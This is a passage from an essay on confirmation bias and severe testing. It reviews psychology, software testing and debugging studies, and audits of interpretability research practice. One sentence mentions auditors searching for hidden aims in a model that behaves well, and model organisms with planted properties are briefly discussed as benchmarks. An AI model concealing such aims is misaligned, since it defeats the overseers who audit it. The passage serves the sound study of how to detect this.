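Likelihood ratios also have a weakness, because they compare only the hypotheses someone has thought to include. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives the example of using a single white swan to compare the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A white swan is impossible under the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. Yet one white swan does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% and not 30%. Similarly, if a feature is active on a court ruling, this strongly supports the hypothesis that it responds to court rulings over the hypothesis that it responds to recipes, but it is not evidence against the hypothesis that the feature responds to all legal text.

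Mayo proposes a stricter standard, severity, which develops an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and it must be highly probable that they would have agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. "False" here covers every alternative within the statistical model, including those nobody proposed.

Suppose the researcher claims that the feature is active on more than 90% of court rulings, and finds it active on all ten rulings picked at random. If the true figure were exactly 90%, this result would occur 35% of the time, so the claim passes with a severity of only 65%. The weaker claim that the feature is active on more than 60% of court rulings passes with a severity of 99.4%, because a feature active on 60% of rulings would rarely be active on all ten. To reach 95% for the stronger claim, the researcher would need 29 successes in a row. Counting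 refutations would not distinguish the two claims, because neither has been refuted.

Severity also depends on how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis. Suppose they try 20 false explanations of a feature, each with a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The likelihood ratio for an explanation that passes is the same as if the researcher had tried no others, but the test is much less severe. Trying 20 explanations would probably have produced at least one pass even if all of them were wrong.

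Van Dongen and Sprenger (2023), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Mayo's account neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. They think severity matters because specific, risky predictions increase the evidence that a test can be expected to provide. In reply, Mayo quotes them as saying that, once the data are in, the strength of the evidence does not depend on how severe the test was.

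This dispute makes little difference when choosing a test, because both sides prefer one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. It matters more when interpreting the results, but whichever statistics researchers use, they should report how many explanations they tried. Readers cannot allow for 19 failed explanations they have never heard of.

### The case for positive testing

The defence of positive testing rests mainly on rarity, and Klayman and Ha think most things people try to explain are rare. They cite schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people, and AIDS, which was much rarer still in the United States when they wrote. Looking for AIDS among people with no known risk factors would have been a very slow way to find a mistake in a theory about its causes. When a property is common, people tend to try to explain its absence instead. If 80% of a population had a disease,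 researchers would ask what made the other 20% immune. People are also unlikely to believe a hypothesis that predicts far too many or far too few cases. These conditions often hold in interpretability too. For example, a typical unit in a sparse autoencoder is inactive on most text.

Austerweil and Griffiths strengthened the argument in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011). They prove that when each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing what the favoured hypothesis predicts is the best strategy both for gaining information and for refuting that hypothesis. The proof assumes that people make predictions in line with Bayes' theorem and test the hypothesis they think most probable, and four experiments supported these assumptions. The proof does not apply directly to "active on court rulings", because that hypothesis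 makes predictions about many passages.

Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, consider the more realistic case in which the tester has thought of only a few of the possible hypotheses. In a game of twenty questions, the best question is one to which half of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes", because either answer then eliminates half of them. A player who could list every hypothesis would have no reason to prefer positive tests. A player who has thought of only a few does have a reason, because most hypotheses are sparse, meaning that they are true of only a small proportion of cases. For almost any question, most of the hypotheses the player has not thought of will predict "no", so choosing a question to which the listed hypotheses predict "yes" brings the split closer to half.

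Perfors and Navarro simulated a game with 128 possible rules, each true of about 20% of cases, and a player who could keep only seven in mind. About 24 of the other 121 rules would predict "yes" to any given question. If all seven of the player's rules also predict "yes", the split is roughly 31 to 97, and by the paper's formula the answer gives 0.80 bits of information on average. If all seven predict "no", the split is about 24 to 104 and the answer gives 0.70 bits. The difference on one question is small, but over a whole game positive testing was far more successful than negative testing and almost as good as asking questions that split the player's seven rules in half.

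To test whether people's hypotheses are sparse, researchers asked 16 participants to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000. The answers included sparse rules such as primes, perfect squares and multiples of 100, but also even and odd numbers, which each cover half the range.

Navarro and Perfors published a fuller version of the theory in 2011. In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) used it to predict that people should favour negative tests when hypotheses cover more than half of all cases. They asked participants to sort 64 drawings of plankton into a target group and the rest, and analysed results from 180 people. Participants knew whether the target group made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the drawings, and could request labelled examples from either group. The most common approach was to request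 equal numbers from each. Among the other participants, more favoured whichever group was rarer, although this shift was statistically significant only in trials with high scores. Overall, 52% of requests were for the target group, which is only a slight preference for positive examples.

Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors (2016), in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search*, found a clearer shift. People asked for less positive evidence as the hypotheses got larger, and mostly for negative evidence when they were large. Positive testing therefore seems to be partly a sensible response to rare properties, at least when people know how rare they are.

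### Where the case is weaker

Positive tests can fail even when the true rule fits few cases. Klayman and Ha point out that "increasing numbers", the rule in Wason's task, covers only about a sixth of all triples, yet positive tests failed there. McKenzie reports that Klayman later thought the participants' mistake was forgetting, when they judged the results, that their tests could not reveal false negatives.

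Perfors and Navarro also assume that the hypotheses are independent, so that knowing what one predicts gives no information about the others. But explanations of a feature are often nested. Someone considering "court rulings" should also consider "legal text", "formal writing" and "text about disputes", each of which includes most or all court rulings. A positive test of "court rulings" is then also a positive test of the broader explanations, so a pass rules out none of them.

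Noise also limits how much a test can reveal. Klayman and Ha show that a test's value depends on how far its expected failure rate exceeds the rate at which even the best possible hypothesis would fail. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 50% chance of being the best available and expects 40% of its positive tests to fail. If the best explanation would fail 10% of them, one failure should lower the researcher's confidence to 12.5% and one pass should raise it to 75%. If the best explanation would fail 35% of them, a failure should lower confidence only to 44% and a pass should raise it only to 54%. The expected failure rate is the same in both cases, but the average change in confidence is 30 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second. When a feature is very noisy, a negative test that rarely fails by accident can be the better choice.

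The most serious difficulty in practice may be that people often have no rival hypothesis in mind. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) warns that different mechanisms in a network can produce the same observation. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) reviews research on whether people look for the information that would separate two hypotheses. They usually do if they can see what both hypotheses predict, but often do not if they have to seek out the rival's prediction themselves.

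In one experiment they describe, 65 advanced medical students had to decide which of two equally common diseases a patient had. The patient had a fever and a rash, and the students knew that 84% of people with disease A get the rash. They could uncover one more figure: how often disease B causes the rash, how often disease A causes the fever, or how often disease B causes the fever. Only the figure for the rash in disease B would give them a likelihood ratio. The students did two problems of this kind, and only 11 chose the useful figure both times, compared with about seven expected from guessing. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a feature is active on 84% of court rulings next needs to find out how often it is active on other legal text.

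## What software testing and debugging studies found

Most of the experiments described so far used short puzzles that had little to do with the participants' own work. Software testers and debuggers are closer to interpretability researchers, because they are trained people working out what a complex artefact does. Testers check whether a program behaves as it should, while debuggers look for the cause of a failure by guessing at a mechanism and testing the guess.

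### Testing what the specification describes

A specification states what a program is supposed to do, such as add two whole numbers between 1 and 100. For that program, software researchers would call entering 40 and 7 a positive test, because the specification describes this case. Entering 250, a letter or nothing would be a negative test, because the specification leaves these cases out. This usage differs slightly from that in earlier sections, because the hypothesis here is that the program works, and someone who believes it expects the program to handle the letter too.

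Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software by using it. Participants tended to test only the functions that the specification described. This tendency was somewhat weaker among experts and among people with a more complete specification, but it did not disappear in either group.

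Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, compared programs with and without errors and found that errors made testers' positive test bias stronger in some cases. In a second study, participants talked aloud while testing, and their comments suggested that they took their hypotheses from the specification.

Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1993), in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, reported that for every test that challenged the program, testers ran roughly four positive ones, which were meant to show it working. They also found that skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one, and still favoured positive tests. Interpretability researchers similarly have no specification of what an attention head is supposed to do.

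### How many failures each kind of test found

Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that the best mix of tests depends on where the errors are. If nearly all of a program's faults affected the cases in its specification, testers would be right to concentrate on those cases, so the four-to-one ratio does not show that testers choose badly.

In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark measured how many failures each kind of test found. In 2011 they asked 14 master's students to write and test a program that calculates bowling scores. Half used test-driven development, writing each test before the code that has to pass it, and the other half wrote their tests after the code, as is traditional. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run each student's tests on everyone else's program.

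Each test received a quality score that gave more points for exposing failures in good programs. For example, if a program failed 10% of all the students' tests, each test it failed earned 0.9 points. If it failed 40%, each of those tests earned 0.6.

| Group and kind of test | Tests | Failures found | Failures per test | Share of group's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-first, positive | 72 | 123 | 1.7 | 35% |
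| Test-first, negative | 29 | 161 | 5.6 | 65% |
| Test-last, positive | 74 | 103 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Test-last, negative | 42 | 187 | 4.5 | 74% |

In the test-first group, negative tests made up 29% of the tests and accounted for 65% of the quality score. The test-last group wrote more negative tests and got even more of its score from them. Across both groups, a negative test found about three times as many failures as a positive one, so these students would probably have found more failures by writing more negative tests.

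The experiment was too small for statistically significant conclusions. A test that broke ten programs counted as ten failures, so the number of failures is not the number of separate faults. The requirements did not settle what should happen in the negative cases, so some failures may only show that two students had different ideas about the right behaviour. Positive tests were still useful, since they found 226 failures in behaviour that the requirements described.

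The usual measures of test quality gave little sign of a problem. On average, the students' tests ran 96% of the statements in their own programs, yet the average program failed 41 of the 217 tests the class wrote. If a student forgets to check for impossible scores, the program has no statement for that check, so the tests can still reach 100% coverage.

### Professionals, deadlines and everyday work

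Experience may not protect people from the bias. In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* (2015), Calikli and Bener gave 174 people Wason's number puzzle and 15 questions based on his card puzzle. The participants were 156 software engineers at companies in Turkey and Canada, and 18 doctoral students in computer engineering who had worked in industry. Calikli and Bener combined 17 measures, such as how many rules a person announced, into a single score for confirmation bias.

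Scores did not differ significantly with years of experience, company size or development method, and professional testers did not differ significantly from developers and analysts. The doctoral students scored clearly better, which Calikli and Bener attribute to the students' practice in abstract reasoning and hypothesis testing. But all 18 students came from one university, and people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to start a doctorate.

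Calikli and Bener also write that Teasley's group found experienced testers to be as biased as novices, but Teasley and colleagues reported a partial benefit from expertise in 1994. The two results are compatible, because experience could improve the tests people write for software without improving their scores on Wason's puzzles. Still, the puzzles seem somewhat relevant to the job, since Calikli and Bener had earlier found that engineers with high bias scores overlooked more defects in the software they tested.

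Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2018), in *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a specification. The students wrote significantly more tests that conformed to the specification than tests that departed from it, and time pressure had no detectable effect on this bias. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, added three replications and pooled all four experiments. In the pooled data, time pressure increased the bias, although results varied between sites for reasons the researchers could not identify. They suggest automating the tests that follow the specification so that people can spend their time on tests that depart from it.

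In *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at a US startup think aloud while doing their ordinary work, rather than set tasks, for up to an hour each. They split the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or changing a line, and judged that 46% involved at least one cognitive bias. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 80% of these actions, compared with 31% of the others.

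Chattopadhyay and colleagues labeled few of the biased actions "confirmation bias". They grouped confirmation bias with selective perception in a category called preconceptions, which covered 115 actions, 69 of which developers reversed. Another category, fixation, covered 477 actions, 428 of which developers reversed. Fixation includes holding on to an initial assumption despite contrary evidence, which is also confirmation bias in the broad sense used here.

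One developer believed that the syntax of a database-style query was causing an error. Chattopadhyay and colleagues blamed this fixation for 91 reversed actions, which took him almost 12 minutes. At one point he tried five changes to the query before noticing that his programming environment had stopped working. None of the five attempts had tested anything, so he had to repeat them all.

The percentages are less reliable than the examples. The researchers labelled actions using transcripts of whole sessions, so knowing that a developer later undid a step may have made them more likely to call it biased. Developers also undo some steps as a normal part of trying things out.

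### How programmers test guesses about a fault

To debug systematically, a programmer observes a failure, guesses its cause, predicts what the program should be doing at some point if the guess is right, and checks that prediction. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) gives the example of a search feature that returns the wrong answer. The developer might guess that the code compares text incorrectly, then check each step of the comparison with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its current values.

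This procedure guards against bias only if the programmer looks for something that other causes would not produce. Confirmation bias sometimes leads programmers to identify the wrong cause of a failure, according to the research review *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017). Programmers can also struggle earlier, when they have no good guess to test. Alaboudi and LaToza describe a developer whose face-detection program failed to compile during a live stream. He spent about 20 minutes testing explanations he found online. Two viewers then suggested that he had not properly linked the program to OpenCV, an image-processing library. He searched for "link to openCv" and soon fixed the fault.

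Alaboudi and LaToza asked 20 people from a graduate software engineering course to debug three short web programs, each with one fault. Many of the participants worked full-time as developers. They first saw only how the program behaved, then received its code and documentation, and finally could edit and run it. They wrote down their hypotheses at each stage.

Without help, participants came up with a median of two hypotheses per fault. At the first stage, 11% of their hypotheses were correct, and 39% were correct by the end. For some tasks, participants were given either two places in the code where the fault might be or two possible explanations with instructions for checking them. They received this help when they first saw the code, and only the second item in each pair was correct.

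Participants fixed the fault in 11 of 20 attempts (55%) without help, 13 of 20 (65%) with the locations and 16 of 20 (80%) with the explanations. Alaboudi and LaToza write that explanations made success six times more likely, but six is the odds ratio after adjusting for experience, knowledge and task difficulty. The locations made no significant difference to whether participants fixed the fault or thought of the right explanation. One participant said that seeing the faulty line narrowed the search but left her unsure how to fix it.

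One of the two explanations was always correct, so the experiment does not show that having a rival hypothesis helps in itself. The participants may have benefited because they had received the answer and only needed to recognise it. An experiment that supplied two wrong explanations, or only the correct one, would help separate these effects.

*Hypothesis-Based Debuggers* (Alaboudi, 2023) presents Hypothesizer, a debugger that collects information about a fault, ranks possible explanations and gives steps for testing each one. Developers fixed significantly more faults with it than with traditional debuggers and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

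Language models can also carry out the whole procedure, as in AutoSD (Kang et al., 2023). The model guesses the cause of a fault and writes a debugger script to test the guess. AutoSD runs the script and returns the result to the model, which decides whether the guess was right. The same model guesses, chooses the test and judges the result, so a bias at any of these steps could affect the conclusion. Language models favoured positive tests in the number puzzle, so developers of such systems have reason to check which tests their models choose.

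### Working backwards from the output

Amy Ko and Brad Myers tried to reduce the need for guessing. In earlier studies of people using Alice, a programming environment for making 3D animations, they had traced half of all programming errors to false assumptions made while debugging other errors. They had also found that 68% of the questions people asked about failures were about why something did not happen. *Designing the Whyline* (2004) describes their tool for asking such questions directly.

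One user, called Ellen in the paper, was making a version of the game Pac-Man. She expected her character to shrink when it touched a ghost, but it stayed the same size. She chose "Why didn't Pac resize?" from a menu, and the Whyline showed the condition in the code that had prevented the change and the events that had made that condition false. Ellen saw that her character had already eaten the big dot, which stops the ghost from chasing. The program was working correctly, and she had misunderstood what had just happened. Without the tool, she might have looked for a bug that did not exist.

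The Whyline answers such a question using a record of the values the program assigned and used. It traces back from the output through the conditions and values that led to it, and leaves out events that did not affect it. Users therefore see evidence that contradicts an assumption even if they have not thought to doubt the assumption.

In six situations that arose both with and without the Whyline, a debugging tool, people who had it finished almost eight times as fast on average. But the comparison included only five people with the tool and four from an earlier study without it.

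Ko and Myers ran a better test of a later version, for the programming language Java, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). They gave 20 master's students two real faults from a program of 150,000 lines. Ten used the Whyline and ten used an ordinary debugger with the same interface. All ten Whyline users solved the first problem, compared with three of the others. Four Whyline users solved the second, harder problem, and nobody in the other group did. Neither group could edit the program, which may have hindered the ordinary debugger group more.

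People using Alice had mostly asked why something did not happen, but the Java users rarely did, even though they could. The second fault was that a class name appeared once in a list when it should have appeared twice, and the students usually began by asking about the name that was there. Ko and Myers do not know whether the students overlooked the "why didn't" questions, avoided them because the answers could take up to a minute, or did not need them.

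The Java Whyline also helped people find the faulty code more than it helped them understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers think this is because the tool shows what caused an output but has no information about what the program was supposed to do.

### What carries over to neural networks

When a program doesn't match its specification, the tester usually concludes that the program is wrong, but when a network doesn't match a researcher's description of it, the description is wrong. The researcher also wrote the description, and can adjust it to fit a surprising result without noticing that the claim has changed. For example, the claim that a head copies names leaves open whether it also copies cities. If it does, the researcher can decide afterwards that "names" included place names all along.

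Because testers tend to prefer cases in the specification, interpretability researchers still have a reason to test inputs that their descriptions leave out. But they cannot infer from the bowling experiment how many such tests to run. Negative tests are productive on students' programs because students often forget to handle unusual scores, whereas a description of a network may be wrong about either the cases it covers or the cases it omits.

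Debugging is a closer match to interpretability work, because the programmer is testing an explanation of behaviour that already exists. But a programmer who acts on a wrong explanation usually finds out, because the program keeps failing. Wason also told his participants when they announced a wrong rule. A wrong description of an attention head doesn't change how the model works, so the researcher may never discover the mistake. An auditor investigating something harmful that a model has visibly done is better placed than one looking for hidden aims in a model that behaves well, because the first auditor at least has an event to explain.

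Researchers often use ablation and activation patching to locate the components that matter for a behaviour. In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, knowing where to look did not help people find the right explanation, even though the programs were readable and under 50 lines long. A researcher is therefore unlikely to learn what a head does just by finding that it is important.

Tracing back from the output is also harder in a network, even though researchers can record every activation. Only a few events in Ellen's game affected whether her character shrank, and the programmer had given the relevant values names such as "isEaten". In GPT-2 small, any of the 144 attention heads may contribute to the next word, and the activations have no such names. To explain why the model did not choose "John", a researcher has to interpret the activations, which brings back the guesswork that the Whyline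 was designed to reduce.

When researchers lack a known answer, they can create one. Čaušević and colleagues also scored the students' tests by making small changes to each program and counting how many of the altered programs the tests caught. Interpretability researchers do something similar with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property so that researchers can score methods for finding it. The bowling results show how such scores can mislead. The students' tests caught more than 80% of the altered programs, even though the original programs failed many of their classmates' tests. The alterations changed code that the students had written, so they could not show whether the tests would detect that a student had forgotten to write some code. Likewise, a method that reliably finds planted properties may miss a kind of property that nobody thought to plant.

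## Whether interpretability practitioners mostly run confirming tests

Software researchers watched people test programs and counted four positive tests for every negative one. Nobody appears to have published a similar study recording which interventions interpretability researchers choose and what they expect each one to show, so it is unknown whether they mostly run tests that their hypotheses should pass. Published papers, surveys and experiments with data scientists provide indirect evidence, and each measures something slightly different.

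*PatchLens* (2026) describes a small workshop that may be the closest anyone has come to observing people as they work with a model's internals. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens, a technique that shows which next word a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The organisers collected surveys and took field notes. One student called the lens "only a partial view", and several asked, without prompting, for a way to test whether the model actually uses what the lens displays. These beginners saw the need for an intervention but had none to choose from, so the workshop could not show whether they would have picked ones that might prove them wrong.

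### What an audit of papers measured

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known papers. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an observed effect to support a causal claim, for example, that patching a head did not also activate another pathway.

One coder reviewed the ten papers. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included what Lin and Liu call a falsifiability test, which would check whether an assumption is false. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis, which examines how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed, and the other seven had none. Five papers treated a measure such as the size of an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required. Lin and Liu picked the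 papers to support their argument, and they say the counts are not an estimate of how common these omissions are in the field.

Two other coders applied the same questions to 30 papers, using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and line of work. Neither identified a paper with a section on assumptions, but this adds little evidence because an abstract would seldom mention such a section. The coders agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.52 for falsifiability and 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on assumptions strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easier to code. But high agreement that the assumptions were missing would have strengthened it too, so the figure could hardly have counted against them.

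Even a perfect audit of this kind would not show how many tests were confirming ones, because a paper can test its hypothesis severely without stating its assumptions. Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small is one of the seven papers with neither a falsifiability test nor a sensitivity analysis. Yet they tested the claim that the name mover heads copy names by feeding the heads a thousand names and comparing the results with those from an average head, and the claim could have failed. They also reported that removing all three heads reduced Mary's lead by only 5%, which fit their account poorly. Another paper might list and test every assumption but try its main hypothesis only on prompts where it was bound to pass.

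To count confirming tests, a coder would have to judge how probable each experiment's result would have been if the hypothesis were false. That is difficult when a paper never states its hypothesis, because the coder would have to guess what the researchers had predicted. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) notes that hypotheses in AI research are often implicit.

A much larger count has a similar limitation. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models, about a fifth of them on mechanistic interpretability. The researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves and agreed with the language model 88% of the time. By the language model's count, 56% of the papers claimed to test whether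 their explanations were faithful, meaning consistent with how the explained model behaves. This figure counts easy tests the same as hard ones.

### Data scientists with explanation tools

Experiments with data scientists measure behaviour more directly, but the participants used different tools. Most of these experiments used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, such as a person's age and education. SHAP users see charts of how inputs relate to outputs and do not ablate or patch anything inside the model.

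Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted people's incomes. Some used SHAP and others used charts from a generalised additive model (GAM), a type of model simple enough to plot one input at a time. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

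Some participants explained the oddities away. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, saw that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded with the highest possible confidence that all was good. The test relied on the same altered data as the chart, so it was unlikely to expose the problem.

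Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people, about half of whom saw charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group voiced suspicion, and the scrambling did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably. One person with scrambled charts wrote that a high income for a married, college-educated private-sector worker "makes actual sense". Respondents could not run their own tests, so the survey is evidence about how people interpret results, not about which tests they choose.

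*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. One group had no interpretability tool and had to write code for any explanation they wanted. They took 20 minutes on average and answered 59% of the questions correctly. The other four groups had a tool, took between three and five minutes, and answered 41% to 44% correctly. The difference in accuracy is a little less than one question out of five.

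Two of the tools were interactive. One, Google's What-If Tool, lets users easily test a guess by editing an input and seeing whether the prediction changes. Participants with interactive tools reported more mental effort than those with static charts, but were no more accurate and spent no more time.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that people with tools settle for an answer that seems good enough. This resembles early stopping, although part of the difference in time must come from the coding that the first group had to do. Prior beliefs are less clearly to blame. Some wrong options matched common beliefs about income, while others only looked obvious on the chart, and people who picked a plausible wrong answer mostly picked one that looked obvious.

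Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, came closer to observing how people choose tests. They asked 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists to think aloud while exploring data on Titanic passengers. Participants could use SHAP or write their own code. The experts formed hypotheses early and used SHAP to check them, while the novices started with the charts and built explanations from them. Many experts decided after a first look that they understood enough, and stopped consulting some of the charts.

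That sounds like confirmation bias, but the experts also ran checks that could have proved them wrong, such as removing data points to see whether a pattern changed and writing code to test their assumptions. Naqvi and colleagues did not count how many of these checks could have gone against the expert's hypothesis. The novices scored slightly higher on ten questions at the end, 81% compared with 74%, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance in such small groups. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and the researchers classed them as experts or novices mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test.

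These studies make it plausible that interpretability researchers accept explanations too readily, because ablation results and activations are at least as ambiguous as a SHAP chart. But these researchers often build their own tools and may know the tools' limits better than the data scientists knew SHAP's.

### What researchers report about themselves

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only models simple enough to read directly. The other 34 had used methods that explain a model after training. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, these 34 could choose more than one answer.

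| How they checked | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 3 |

The five people who relied on their expectations openly treated agreement with a prior belief as a reason not to test. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can also favor prior beliefs. If a model has learned an unfamiliar way of solving a problem, an expert may reject a correct account of it and accept a false but familiar one. Some respondents may not have known what else to do, since 15 of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

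Only four of the 43 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, and the published results do not show how those four checked their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues also direct their criticism mainly at methods meant to help users, and exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding.

Interpretability researchers have complained for years that their colleagues treat hypotheses as conclusions. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos thought the main obstacle was too little emphasis on specific, falsifiable hypotheses. They complained that researchers often did not say in advance which results would support a hypothesis or count against it. In 2024, Vilas and colleagues wrote that more studies were testing hypotheses rigorously, though they still saw plenty of room for improvement.

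These judgements deserve some weight because the critics know the literature well. But claims that later failed are easier to remember than claims that held up, and none of the critics counted either kind. The judgements also describe published work, which may differ from what researchers test.

### Other reasons for a record of passing tests

If a review of the interpretability literature found that nearly every reported test supported its hypothesis, there could be several explanations other than researchers favouring confirming tests.

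Selective publication could produce a published record of successful tests even if every test were severe. Suppose a team tests 20 guesses about different components, drops the 15 that fail, and writes papers about the five that pass. Readers would see only the successes and be misled about how reliable those five explanations are. The remedy would be to report the failures, since the team already chooses good tests.

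The history of a paper's code repository might contain tests that the paper leaves out, but researchers can also delete failed experiments before they publish the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research by running the code behind it, including repositories written by human researchers. Those repositories took longest to evaluate, at 3.35 hours compared with 1.0 hour for a replication of a known result, because they had larger codebases and more complex documentation.

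Some apparently confirming tests may really be exploration, where the researcher doesn't yet have a hypothesis to test in a biased way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory work. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time across the model to find out which ones matter. In confirmatory work, they already have a circuit in mind and patch many components together to check that it accounts for the task.

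The usual workflow can make exploration hard to distinguish from evaluation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers typically start from a behaviour that the model performs well, because the mechanism is then reliably present. They intervene, measure the effect and revise the circuit until it becomes stable. If they then evaluate the circuit on the prompts they used to revise it, it will probably pass, because they have already adjusted it to fit them. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes the same problem in experimental computing, where researchers often develop and evaluate a system on the same benchmarks. Exploration is therefore a good explanation for positive tests early in a project, but not for a final evaluation on prompts the researchers have already used.

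Unbiased researchers can also miss informative tests if they rely on standard tools. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* points out that the usual method, patching one site at a time, leaves out two interventions that would directly test whether a head's effect carries over. It analyzes a broad class of hypotheses in which the output is a cubic function of the activity at several sites. When the connections between sites are of a simple linear kind, patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions along which these hypotheses differ if there are two sites, and 71.4% if there are five. Many researchers probably use this method anyway, since 18 of the 34 survey respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten cited rigorous research behind it.

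Practical limits are harder to separate from bias. Running one more sentence about Mary and John takes seconds, while testing a rival hypothesis may require new prompts, a new measure of success and many more runs of the model. Ten of the 34 respondents had trouble getting the computing resources or data they needed. But some disconfirming tests take almost no extra work, such as recording a feature's activity on contracts after already recording it on court rulings. Practical limits would not explain why a researcher skipped that test.

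Incentives could explain a preference for confirming tests, since the main contribution of 77% of the papers in the 617-paper survey was a new method, and people who propose a method want to show that it works. In Lin and Liu's audit, the only two papers that clearly separated a good score from proof of a causal claim were mainly critiques of existing methods. Researchers may look harder for failures when they hope to publish one, but two papers are too few to establish this. An explanation based on incentives would not rule out confirmation bias, because incentives are a cause of its motivated form.

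### What a direct study would have to record

A study could separate these explanations by recording researchers' work as it happened. Before seeing each test result, participants would need to write down their current hypothesis, the rival hypotheses they were considering and the result they expected. Otherwise they could adjust their hypothesis afterwards, and nobody could tell whether the result had contradicted the original one.

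Designers of AI agents for interpretability already collect much of this information. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), built on Claude Opus 4.1, analyses its latest results, lists three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent plans its observations of a component before it writes any code, and the plan must include the expected result and how to interpret it. Human researchers could record similar information in a short form in their notebooks.

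The study would also have to record every test participants ran or considered, including reruns and tests left out of the final write-up, and when they decided to stop. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* warns that researchers tend to accept a welcome result but search an unwelcome one for mistakes. Suppose a participant reruns 60% of experiments that go against the hypothesis and 10% of those that support it. Even if every test were fair, errors that favour the hypothesis would go uncaught more often.

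Independent coders could then estimate how probable each possible result was under the participant's hypothesis and under its strongest rival. The coders should not know the actual result, because they might judge the test by it, as the researchers who watched developers at work may have done.

Even with this record, it would be unclear why participants chose their tests. To find out, the experimenters could give participants different starting hypotheses about the same component, for example by telling half that an attention head seems to copy names and the other half that it seems to suppress repeated words. Either hypothesis predicts that ablating the head will change the model's output, so only the direction of the change would distinguish them. If each group favoured tests that its own hypothesis was bound to pass, the starting hypothesis must have influenced the choice, since everything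 else was the same. Participants should not have read about the head before, and the experimenters should know what it does, perhaps because they trained the model to have it.

| Possible explanation | What the study would look for |
|---|---|
| Selective publication | Failed tests in the records that are missing from the write-ups |
| Early exploration | Easy tests at the start, followed by harder ones on new inputs |
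| Tool defaults | Different choices when the software offers a different standard test |
| Cost | Cheap disconfirming tests used, expensive ones skipped |
| Incentives | More disconfirming tests when participants are rewarded for finding a failure |
| Biased choice of tests | Different tests of the same component, each favouring the participant's starting hypothesis |

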